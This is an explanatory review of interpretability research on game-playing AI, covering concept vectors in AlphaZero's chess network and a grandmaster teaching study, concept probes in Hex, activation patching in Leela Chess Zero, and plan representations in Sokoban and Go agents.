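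AlphaZero's search explores many continuations of a position. It prefers one of them, a sequence of $T$ future positions, over others that it visited less or valued lower. Schut and colleagues assume that this preference has a reason and that the reason shows up in the activations. Let $\mathbf{z}^+_{t,l}$ be the activations of layer $l$ at the $t$-th position of the preferred line, and $\mathbf{z}^-_{t,l}$ those at the same depth of a rejected line. The vector for concept $c$ is the solution to

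$$\min_{\mathbf{v}_{c,l}} \|\mathbf{v}_{c,l}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}_{c,l}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^+_{t,l} \;\geq\; \mathbf{v}_{c,l}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^-_{t,l} \quad \text{for all } t \leq T$$

The product $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$ is a weighted sum that measures how strongly the concept is present. Each constraint requires the preferred line to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at the same depth. As with the earlier probes, keeping the weights' absolute values small favours vectors that use few activations. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

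When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality so that the preferred line has to contain less of the concept. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, they apply the constraint at every second position. They also skip pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero may have chosen between those arbitrarily.

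A vector of zeros trivially solves the problem as written, because it satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible norm. A working version must exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap must be at least 1, and a layer has only three activations. The preferred line differs from the rejected one by $(2, -1, 0)$ at the first position and by $(1, 0.5, 0)$ at the second. The solution is $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0, 0)$, which uses only the first activation and gives gaps of 2 and 1.

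Real layers can have thousands of activations, and one rejected line supplies few constraints, so a great many vectors would satisfy them. The full method adds rejected lines that leave the preferred one at later moves:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}_{c,l}} \|\mathbf{v}_{c,l}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}_{c,l}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^+_{t,l} \;\geq\; \mathbf{v}_{c,l}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^-_{t,l,j} \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,\; j \leq \tilde{T}$$

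Here $j$ is the move at which the rejected line branches off. The last branching point, $\tilde{T}$, is generally $T - 5$, which leaves each rejected line enough moves to develop. The extra constraints make it less likely that the vector reflects noise or mixes several concepts.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) illustrates why late branches are useful. The researchers asked language models for properties that separate the positions after a good move from those after a weaker one. One answer was that Black had a pawn on d6. This was true of every good position and none of the bad ones, but it had little to do with who stood better. It failed on late branches, where play began with the same good moves and went wrong later, because the pawn was still on d6.

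Another risk is that a vector measures only how well AlphaZero is doing. The search prefers lines that lead to high values, so a direction that represents a good position in general could satisfy most of the constraints without explaining any plan. The optimization cannot separate such a direction from a specific chess idea, so the later filters have to.

### Where they looked

To choose layers, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmaster games through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they calculated the rank, the number of independent directions the activations span. In layer 19, the last one in the main body of the network, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games. The raw inputs had almost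 equal ranks, 728 and 730, so a greater variety of positions doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers treat this as evidence that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The evidence is indirect because both ranks come from AlphaZero's network. That network trained on positions from its own games, so it may simply respond in more varied ways to familiar kinds of positions. Human games also omit the ideas that grandmasters considered and rejected.

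To choose positions, Schut and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero whose ratings differ by 75 Elo points, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions in which the two networks preferred different moves, and their preprint reports 3,974 of them. The stronger network presumably gained its advantage late in training, so these positions should involve difficult ideas. But an idea that AlphaZero learned late may not be new to people. The bishop pair also became clearest in AlphaZero's activations very late, and chess books have discussed it for generations.

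### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The optimization produces many vectors, including some that fit a single position and some that represent familiar ideas. The teachability filter asks whether a vector picks out positions from which another network can learn. Schut and colleagues first collect prototypes, which are positions whose preferred and rejected lines satisfy the vector's constraints. As the student, they take the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agrees with the final network's top move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They then train it on some of the prototypes to lower the loss

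$$\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\right)$$

where $\pi_t$ and $\pi_s$ are the move probabilities of teacher and student, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly. The test is how often the student picks the teacher's top move in prototypes it has not trained on.

A stronger teacher might improve the student with any positions, so a control student learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. In the results for the 16,000-step checkpoint, students trained on prototypes learned the concept faster than the control. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that had taken self-play between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps. The control also helps with the "going well" problem, because prototypes of such a general direction would resemble other positions with a clear best plan and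 should teach no better than random ones.

In the same experiment, the network's architecture could already represent these ideas, and the student learned them quickly once it was given move targets from the relevant positions. Self-play provides this feedback too, but scatters it among millions of positions that concern other things. The speeds aren't fully comparable, because self-play was improving all of the network's chess at the same time. Some of what the prototypes taught was also general skill, since training on them raised the student's agreement with the teacher in random positions by more than training on random positions did.

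This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than two in a hundred survived both. It compares how well two sets of directions can reconstruct a concept vector. One set, $\mathbf{u}^h_i$, comes from the activations on human games and the other, $\mathbf{u}^a_i$, from those on AlphaZero's games. With $k$ directions from each set, the novelty score is

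$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\beta}}\left\|\mathbf{v}_{c,l} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}^h_i\right\|^2 - \min_{\boldsymbol{\gamma}}\left\|\mathbf{v}_{c,l} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}^a_i\right\|^2$$

Each term is the smallest possible reconstruction error, so a positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector more accurately. The researchers kept a vector only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried.

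A concept can pass this filter without being absent from human games. If the human directions left an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's left 0.29, the vector would pass, even though most of it lies within what human games span. The filter only shows which set of games a concept fits better, so finding out whether the concept was new to grandmasters requires testing them.

### A bishop detour and a queen sacrifice

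The prototype for one of the surviving concepts is a position from the ninth move of a game. The grandmaster who saw it as a puzzle moved White's bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps control the centre, as textbooks recommend. AlphaZero moves the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour seems to have achieved nothing except moving Black's pawn.

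In AlphaZero's line, Black then castles and the two sides exchange pieces in the centre. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is 9 points for 6 by the usual values. White has no immediate checkmate and continues developing pieces, but stands better because the pawn's advance has left Black's king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose. The bishop's detour therefore prepares a sacrifice four moves later.

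A second prototype of the same concept looks different. White makes a quiet queen move and, in one line, later sacrifices a pawn directly in front of White's king to open the position. The grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, but they concede that it is not immediately clear what the two examples share. They also fitted a graph relating this concept to the human ones, which linked it to space and to recapturing pieces, but those links are too broad to define an idea.

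### Testing four world champions

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. In the first phase, a player tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, the player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, but without names or explanations for the concepts. In the third, the player tried new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases.

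According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as a failure, which reduces credit for lucky guesses.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +3 |
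| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +1 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +11 |

The overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Nearly half of the gain came from the first player, who started at zero and could not have done worse. The fourth player barely improved. If teaching had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse, all four would still improve one time in 16.

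Of the 13 concepts, players did better on eight after teaching, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The 2025 paper calls this gain statistically significant and reports a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to be consistent with these counts. The standard error would be about 0.3 even if the individual results were as close together as the counts and average permit. On that most favourable assumption, the average gain would be a little under three standard errors above zero instead of seven, which is still some evidence of improvement.

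Random assignment protects against a systematic difference in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles, but with four puzzles per concept, one set could still be noticeably easier by chance. The study also lacked a control group, which is a more serious problem. The researchers note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, though they think champions are less susceptible because they routinely search for such moves. That view warrants some caution, because teaching the student networks one concept also improved their choices in random positions.

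The published results do not show whether players learned particular concepts or just learned to expect AlphaZero's style. A better test would give some players random positions from AlphaZero's games to study, as the researchers did with the networks, or include puzzles from concepts that a player had not been taught. The abstract of the 2025 paper calls the study preliminary and a proof of concept.

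No other team appears to have repeated the study. World champions are hard to recruit, and AlphaZero's code, its games and the players' individual answers remain private. The puzzles are public, so others could at least rerun the human part. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* points out that the analysis covers only standard chess positions. It is unknown whether the concepts extracted from AlphaZero would still apply if the pieces started on other squares.

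### Learning from engines in Go

Go offers a much larger, though less controlled, record of humans learning from self-play systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues as showing that human players improved after superhuman programs appeared, by breaking away from traditional strategies. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how what they call strategic tension changed in professional play between 1980 and 2026. Strategic tension is high when many groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another, so that one move can affect several parts of the board.

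Tension in professional Go games was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and stayed above its old level. Professionals after 2016 played with consistently more tension than those before, close to the level of the self-play program Leela Zero. The timing of the peak is consistent with influence from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016, but the rise started eight years earlier. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to the first programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. Unlike AlphaZero, those programs did not learn the game through self-play.

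Other habits did not converge. Modern professionals play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with enemy stones, while a mixed group of tournament programs did the opposite. The data are correlational, and the measure relies on evaluations by KataGo, another neural Go engine. The data make it plausible that people can learn something from engines about handling the whole board, but they don't identify any specific concept that people learned this way.

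### New concepts or new combinations

"New" can mean that AlphaZero represents something that has no counterpart in human chess, or that it combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Schut and colleagues include both in "superhuman knowledge", which covers knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they have. They acknowledge that a newly discovered concept may be closely related to general ones such as sacrifice or long-term weakness, and that any description in words will resemble existing ideas because it uses the words for those ideas.

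Their examples look like combinations of familiar ideas. Grandmasters have long known how to provoke a pawn weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but the champion missed that provoking the weakness made the sacrifice work in this position. The players also had only four examples per concept and no explanation in words, so what they learned must have been close to what they already knew. The researchers suspect that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, people and AlphaZero differ mainly in when they apply a concept.

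A new combination can still count as a new concept here if training makes it easy to read from the network. A fork combines two attacks, and a mate threat combines the positions of several pieces, yet each is useful to represent as a single property. In the bishop example, neither the sacrifice nor the pawn on h6 is good for White in itself. A network that represents the combination directly can capture the value of having both together, which a weighted sum of the two separate properties cannot express.

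Researchers could test how far AlphaZero's concepts reduce to human ones by trying to predict each concept's strength, $\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}$, from a list of human concepts, first one at a time and then in combination. If pairs or triples of human concepts predicted it well, it would be right to call the AlphaZero concept a new combination of familiar ones. If none did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the list might be incomplete.

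Press and Golubev provide some evidence on a related question without looking inside the engine. They have a language model write short programs that each test for a chess motif, such as a lead in material. They keep a motif if it occurs more often in winning than in losing positions and doesn't overlap too much with a stronger one. Most of the resulting motifs are familiar, such as extra material and the bishop pair, but some combine several ideas or have no obvious place in chess teaching. One counts material only in a block of squares in the middle of the board.

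They then tested whether the motifs selected for a move still separated good from bad positions in continuations the method had not seen. The score is the lowest accuracy across three groups of positions, including those that go wrong late. The best model's motifs averaged 29.6%, against 3.1% when the same model proposed motifs directly. Picking the best motif for each move from all eight models' selections raised the score to 66%. This figure is inflated because the choice used the test answers, but it suggests that human-readable rules may account for a good part of an engine's preferences once someone finds the right ones.

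Researchers also disagree over whether training language models with reward adds skills or recombines old ones. In AlphaZero's case, the combinations cannot have come from human games, because self-play produced both the familiar parts and the unfamiliar ways of joining them. The grandmaster study gives modest evidence that some of those ways were useful and not yet part of the champions' repertoire. The researchers did not change the activations along the extracted directions to see whether AlphaZero's play would change, so the study does not establish whether those directions play any role in its choice of moves.

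## Hex, Leela Chess Zero and Sokoban: whether the learned concepts are used

The study of AlphaZero's chess network did not test whether the network uses the concepts found in it. Other teams have tested this in three game-playing systems. In Hex, researchers gave an AlphaZero-style program positions that it could win only by using a particular pattern. In Leela Chess Zero, they replaced some of the network's activations and measured the effect on its choice of move. In the puzzle game Sokoban, they added a plan of their own to an agent's activations and checked whether the agent carried it out.

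### Hex boards with one saving reply

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board. Pieces stay where they are placed, and a game cannot end in a draw. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied an agent that A. L. Jones had trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9×9 board. They examined 21 checkpoints for nine patterns that guides teach human players.

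The simplest pattern is the bridge, two pieces that don't touch but have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can fill the other to connect the pieces. Some other patterns are larger versions of the bridge or connect a piece to an edge. Others identify cells where a player should not move, such as a dead cell, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills it.

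For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. They placed the pattern in different positions and added random enemy pieces. The boards without the pattern had the same number of pieces, but the pattern's own pieces were scattered. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to tell the two kinds of board apart.

As a control, they shuffled the boards, moving every cell to a new place with the same rearrangement each time, and fitted new probes to the network's activations on the shuffled boards. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original but means nothing in Hex, so if probes do equally well on both, their accuracy doesn't depend on the network's knowledge of the game. They therefore scored each concept by its selectivity, the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on shuffled ones. For example, accuracies of 95% on real boards and 70% on shuffled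 ones would give a selectivity of 25 points.

Selectivity was high for most patterns but low for two involving ladders, rows of forced moves along an edge, because probes could easily detect these two patterns even on shuffled boards. The researchers suggest that patterns at the edge have fewer possible arrangements.

They then built 100 boards for each pattern to test whether the agent could use it. In the test for the bridge, Black's bridge is the last link in a chain between Black's two edges, and White has a chain that reaches the bridge from both sides. White fills one of the bridge's two cells. Black wins by filling the other and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the agent could win with all the patterns that help a player connect.

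It did worse with dead cells and similar patterns. Even at the end of training, it wasted a move on such a cell in 25% of the tests, and the probes also did worse on these patterns. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent has no reason to avoid a wasted move that leaves the outcome unchanged. If Black can waste a move and still win, the reward is +1 either way. Their explanation fits the idea that concepts depend on feedback that separates better from worse behaviour.

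The researchers acknowledge that an agent could pass all the tests for connecting patterns by following one general rule, which is to interrupt a chain that is about to win. The tested agent's results differed between patterns, so the particular pattern seems to matter, but the differences were small. The researchers also did not check whether the agent misplays the boards on which a probe fails to find the pattern. Their results show that the agent can represent these patterns and can play the right moves, but not that it uses the representations to choose the moves.

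### The search finds the move before the network does

Lovering and colleagues ran the tests both with the tree search and with the network's policy output alone. Success rose earlier in training with the search than with the policy output alone. Substantial improvement began about halfway through training, and the agent knew the bridge well enough to act on it about 60% of the way through. Across the patterns, test results also improved before probe accuracy did, counting a 5% rise over the starting value as the first improvement.

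The search can find the right reply without any concept of a bridge. In the test position, Black wins at once by filling the second cell. A simulation that tries this move reaches the end of the game and gets the true score, so the training target can favour the move even if the network's estimates are poor. A network trained on many such targets from different parts of the board can reduce its error by detecting what the positions have in common.

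The search thus turns the rules into specific feedback about single moves. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search seems to discover the concepts and that the network learns them later. They note that the reverse order was also possible, because the value output learns from game results too, and the network could have learned a pattern that way before the search used it.

The test boards give the search an advantage, though, because they are all within a few moves of the end. In the middle of a game, the search relies more on the network's own estimates, so the network can learn less from it until those estimates improve. The experiment therefore shows that search can supply a concept near the end of a game, but it is weaker evidence about concepts that only help 30 moves later.

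The same agent also had to learn which cells are neighbours, because its network receives the board as a plain list of cells with no indication of how they are arranged. Lovering and colleagues measured how similar the first layer's weights were for different cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were almost exactly the ones that touch on the board. This knowledge began to improve about halfway through training, after the first gains in the tests. Simple concepts, such as the shape of the board, seem to have developed in parallel with complex ones rather than before them.

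The layers where probes detected a pattern best depended on how close the pattern was to deciding the game. These were the final layers when the pattern's pieces already connected to the edges, so that using it would win, and the middle layers when the same pattern stood alone in the middle of the board. Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations. Recognising an immediate win requires combining information from the whole board, which may take more layers. Such a pattern also determines the next move, so it may be most useful close to the output. Smaller networks with two and four layers gave the same result. Similarly, in AlphaZero's chess network, mate threats kept getting clearer in the later layers, while material was clearest early on.

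### Swapping activations in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, intervened on the activations of Leela Chess Zero to test whether the network represents moves that it would make later in the game. They used only its policy output, without search.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves more than 10% probability, because such moves may be easy to find by rules of thumb. They then kept the roughly 22,500 puzzles in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% probability and the opponent's reply was predictable.

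In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, its activations should contain information about the rook move before White has moved. Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so h4 is a natural place to look for that information.

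Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which has four steps:

1. They make a "corrupted" copy of the puzzle by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They choose a change that makes Leela drop the winning move below 10% probability but hardly affects the smaller network, so the difference is probably too subtle for simple rules of thumb.
2. They run Leela on both positions and save the activations from the corrupted one.
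3. They run Leela on the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replace the activations of one square with the saved ones. The remaining layers then continue as usual.
4. They measure how much the probability of the winning move falls, and repeat the process for every square and layer.

If the probability is $p$ before the swap and $p'$ after it, the size of the effect is the fall in log odds:

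$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

At layer 10, swapping the square of the later move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle averaged 0.55. In early layers, the largest effect came from the square where the two positions differed. The later move's square became important in the middle layers, and the immediate move's square (g6) in the last ones.

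This pattern suggests that information travels from h4 to g6 inside the network, and Jenner and colleagues found one route. Transformers move information between squares through components called attention heads, which assign a weight to each pair of squares. In one layer 12 head, the weight from the later move's square to the immediate move's square was often large. Setting this one weight to zero reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

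Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between, such as a "rook head" for rooks. In puzzles with further moves to come, the researchers blocked information from leaving the later move's square through the heads for the piece that would land there. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network appears to use a piece's own heads to work out what that piece would do on its new square.

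The team also trained a probe to find the later move's square. It compares the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of each candidate square $y$ with those of the immediate move's square, $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^{\top} U^{\top} V \mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $t_3$ is the later move's square. Training determines the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the offset $c$, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The probe was right 92% of the time on Leela and 15% on a copy with random parameters.

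The probe could have scored 92% even if no later layer used those activations. The swaps and blocked connections show that Leela's choice of move depends on them, at least in puzzles of this kind. The researchers selected difficult puzzles that Leela solves, and most involve a sacrifice. Effects were weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move, so the results may not apply to ordinary positions.

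*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends the tests to longer lines. Diogo Cruz found effects from the solver's third move and some sign of effects from the fourth, which seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The effects depended strongly on the type of puzzle. In 609 puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one possible future. Probes also detected where the opponent would reply, but swapping the activations on those squares had no significant direct effect. Cruz thinks the network may use this information indirectly, in a way that these swaps do not capture.

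### The right answer, overridden

Look-ahead that affects the output may still not determine which move the network chooses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* derives a move choice from each of Leela's layers and finds many puzzles that a middle layer solves but the final output gets wrong. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, and repeated the earlier tests on them. Look-ahead worked much as it had in those tests, with somewhat smaller effects. In 87% of the puzzles, the solution included a sacrifice, and in 68%, the network played a quiet move instead.

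Late layers generally shifted probability toward safer moves. To test whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers changed activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 92.4% of a general puzzle collection, up from 88.6%, and 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change probably did more than recover solutions that earlier layers had found. It made the network more aggressive, which helps because many puzzles reward sacrifices.

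The training objective did not favour these errors. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. So the network would have received the right target if such positions had come up in training, but the researchers think they most likely never did. A preference for safety presumably helped in the games that the network did learn from. A network can therefore fail to learn a move that its objective favours if the relevant positions are missing from the training data.

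Leela's training also limits what these studies can show about reward. According to Jenner and colleagues, this version learned by imitating search results from an earlier network, without generating its own games. The researchers then adjusted it to work without the history of the game. Its training targets had the same form as AlphaZero's, but they came from a program that already looked ahead, so it is perhaps less surprising that a network trained to predict them learns to look ahead. A stronger test would use a learner with no look-ahead search to imitate.

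### Sokoban: plans without a search to imitate

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned from reward without a tree search or a program for predicting future positions. Its network has three layers, which keep a memory of 32 numbers for every square and run three times before each move.

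For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained an agent of the same design. It receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. An agent that solves a four-box level in 40 steps, without ever pushing a box off a target, earns 4 + 10 − 4 = 10. The feedback is dense because even a beginner that never finishes a level earns more when it gets a box onto a target. But the reward for one box can also lead an agent to make a push that blocks the others.

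Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each concept has five values, the four directions and "never". Unlike material in chess, both concepts depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a square only after watching the rest of the episode.

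A linear probe that used only the 32 numbers for a square predicted both concepts far better than a probe on the raw board. Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave its network 15 extra rounds of computation. The routes became more accurate over those rounds, as one would expect if the network was working on a plan.

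### Writing a different plan into the network

The probe has a vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ for each value $k$ of a concept. To make the network represent a square as having that value, Bush and colleagues added the vector to the square's activations $\mathbf{g}$:

$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{w}_k$$

The researchers designed levels with a short and a long solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one type of level, the agent can reach the boxes by two paths. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short path, and a direction vector that pointed the agent onto the long one. In the other type, they did the same for a box's route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

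| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied greatly from one set to another. Any strong disturbance on the short path may make the agent avoid it. The probe vectors still did much better in every case.

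These results are more informative than a fall in performance would be, because damaging a network can make it play worse for many reasons. Here the agent completed the level by the route the researchers had chosen, so the vectors do seem to represent the concepts that the probes were trained to detect.

Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent toward better play. They built 200 levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns +1 immediately but closes the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels by default and most of them when given extra steps to think. Adding the right directions to its activations let it solve levels without the extra steps.

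### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. The two concepts largely emerged early in this period. For each checkpoint, they also counted how many more levels the agent solved when it first stood still for five steps. Checkpoints with clearer concepts gained more from the extra time, and the agent benefited reliably only once the concepts were well developed.

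We would expect this correlation if the agent uses the concepts to plan, but it would be weak evidence without the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the benefit of extra time also appeared within the first 70 million moves. It then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, presumably because the agent no longer needed the extra time there.

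Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that their agent often walks in circles before it pushes a box. Its plan, as decoded by a probe, changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but a premature push can lose it the +10 for finishing, so a delay can increase its total reward. They conclude that training encourages the agent to take more time to compute.

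### Readable plans that are hard to change

The levels that Bush and colleagues designed were simple, so Taufeeque and colleagues tried interventions on standard hard ones. They made the smallest change to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ that would raise the probe's score for a direction to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{p})}{\|\mathbf{p}\|^2}\,\mathbf{p}$$

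Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the probe's weight vector for that direction. They then recorded how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. In the last column of the table below, success means that any of the alternatives worked without leaving a box obviously stuck. The F1 score measures how well each probe predicts, where 100 is perfect.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Behaviour follows, average | Behaviour follows, best alternative |
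|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes for the next box and the agent's direction both predicted reasonably well, the first slightly better, but changing the representations they read rarely changed what the agent did. Only changing the representations of the boxes' directions had a strong effect. A researcher relying on the F1 scores would have concluded that the agent uses all of these concepts.

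A failed intervention does not prove that a concept is unused, either. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the same agent without relying on probes. The agent's three layers contain 96 channels, each of which is a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of them mark the future paths of boxes or of the agent. In one such channel, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right.

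When they changed these channels directly, success rose from the probes' best scores of 82.5% to 86.3% for box directions and 20.7% to 53.2% for the agent's direction. They explain that the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so part of each probe intervention was wasted. The agent's own direction matters only when it isn't pushing a box, which helps explain why its score stayed lower. This may also explain why Bush and colleagues had so much success with the agent's path, since in their levels the agent first had to walk to the boxes.

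To test how much the agent depends on the path channels, the team erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, and the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

The agent builds a plan through the connections between its channels. Some connections start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Others extend a segment by one square in its own direction, so the weights encode where a box ends up after a push. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the one with the higher activation suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a test level, both paths stayed active.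 They found the same kinds of connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

The agent started without a model of what its moves do and had no search to imitate. It learned part of such a model from reward, which is better evidence for the power of reward than Leela's look-ahead. However, the interventions leave open what to call the process. Bush and colleagues interpret it as a search that works forward from boxes and backward from targets and revises bad routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compares complete plans by their value, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The 2025 analysis found that paths compete, but not by their expected reward.

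The penalty of 0.1 per step, for example, should make shorter paths more valuable, yet the path channels do not record a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because all paths grow at about the same speed and the shorter one connects a box to its target sooner. The researchers used this explanation to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The agent therefore chooses between paths without representing their lengths, although the researchers think its value output probably does estimate the remaining length, by counting the active squares in the path channels.

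## Go: ladders and encircled groups

The Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter path without representing its length, so a system can do well with an incomplete concept. Go programs show that the gap can be large even when feedback is abundant. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations before every move, but it was slow to learn ladders, a tactic that beginners meet in their first lessons. KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way, trained for years and plays far better than any human, but it misjudged a kind of position, involving encircled groups, that a person with a few months' experience can handle.

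### Liberties, capture and the ladder

Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move once placed. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group then comes off the board.

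A ladder is a chase that starts when a group has one liberty left. The defender adds a stone there, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. This repeats one step further along a diagonal each time. If the chase runs into the edge of the board or the attacker's stones, the group dies. If it reaches another of the defender's stones, the group escapes and usually leaves the attacker in serious trouble. Neither player has much choice during the chase, but the outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board that the chase takes dozens of moves to reach.

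After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played greedily to capture stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of life and death (whether a group can avoid capture). Silver and colleagues were surprised that it learned ladders only much later.

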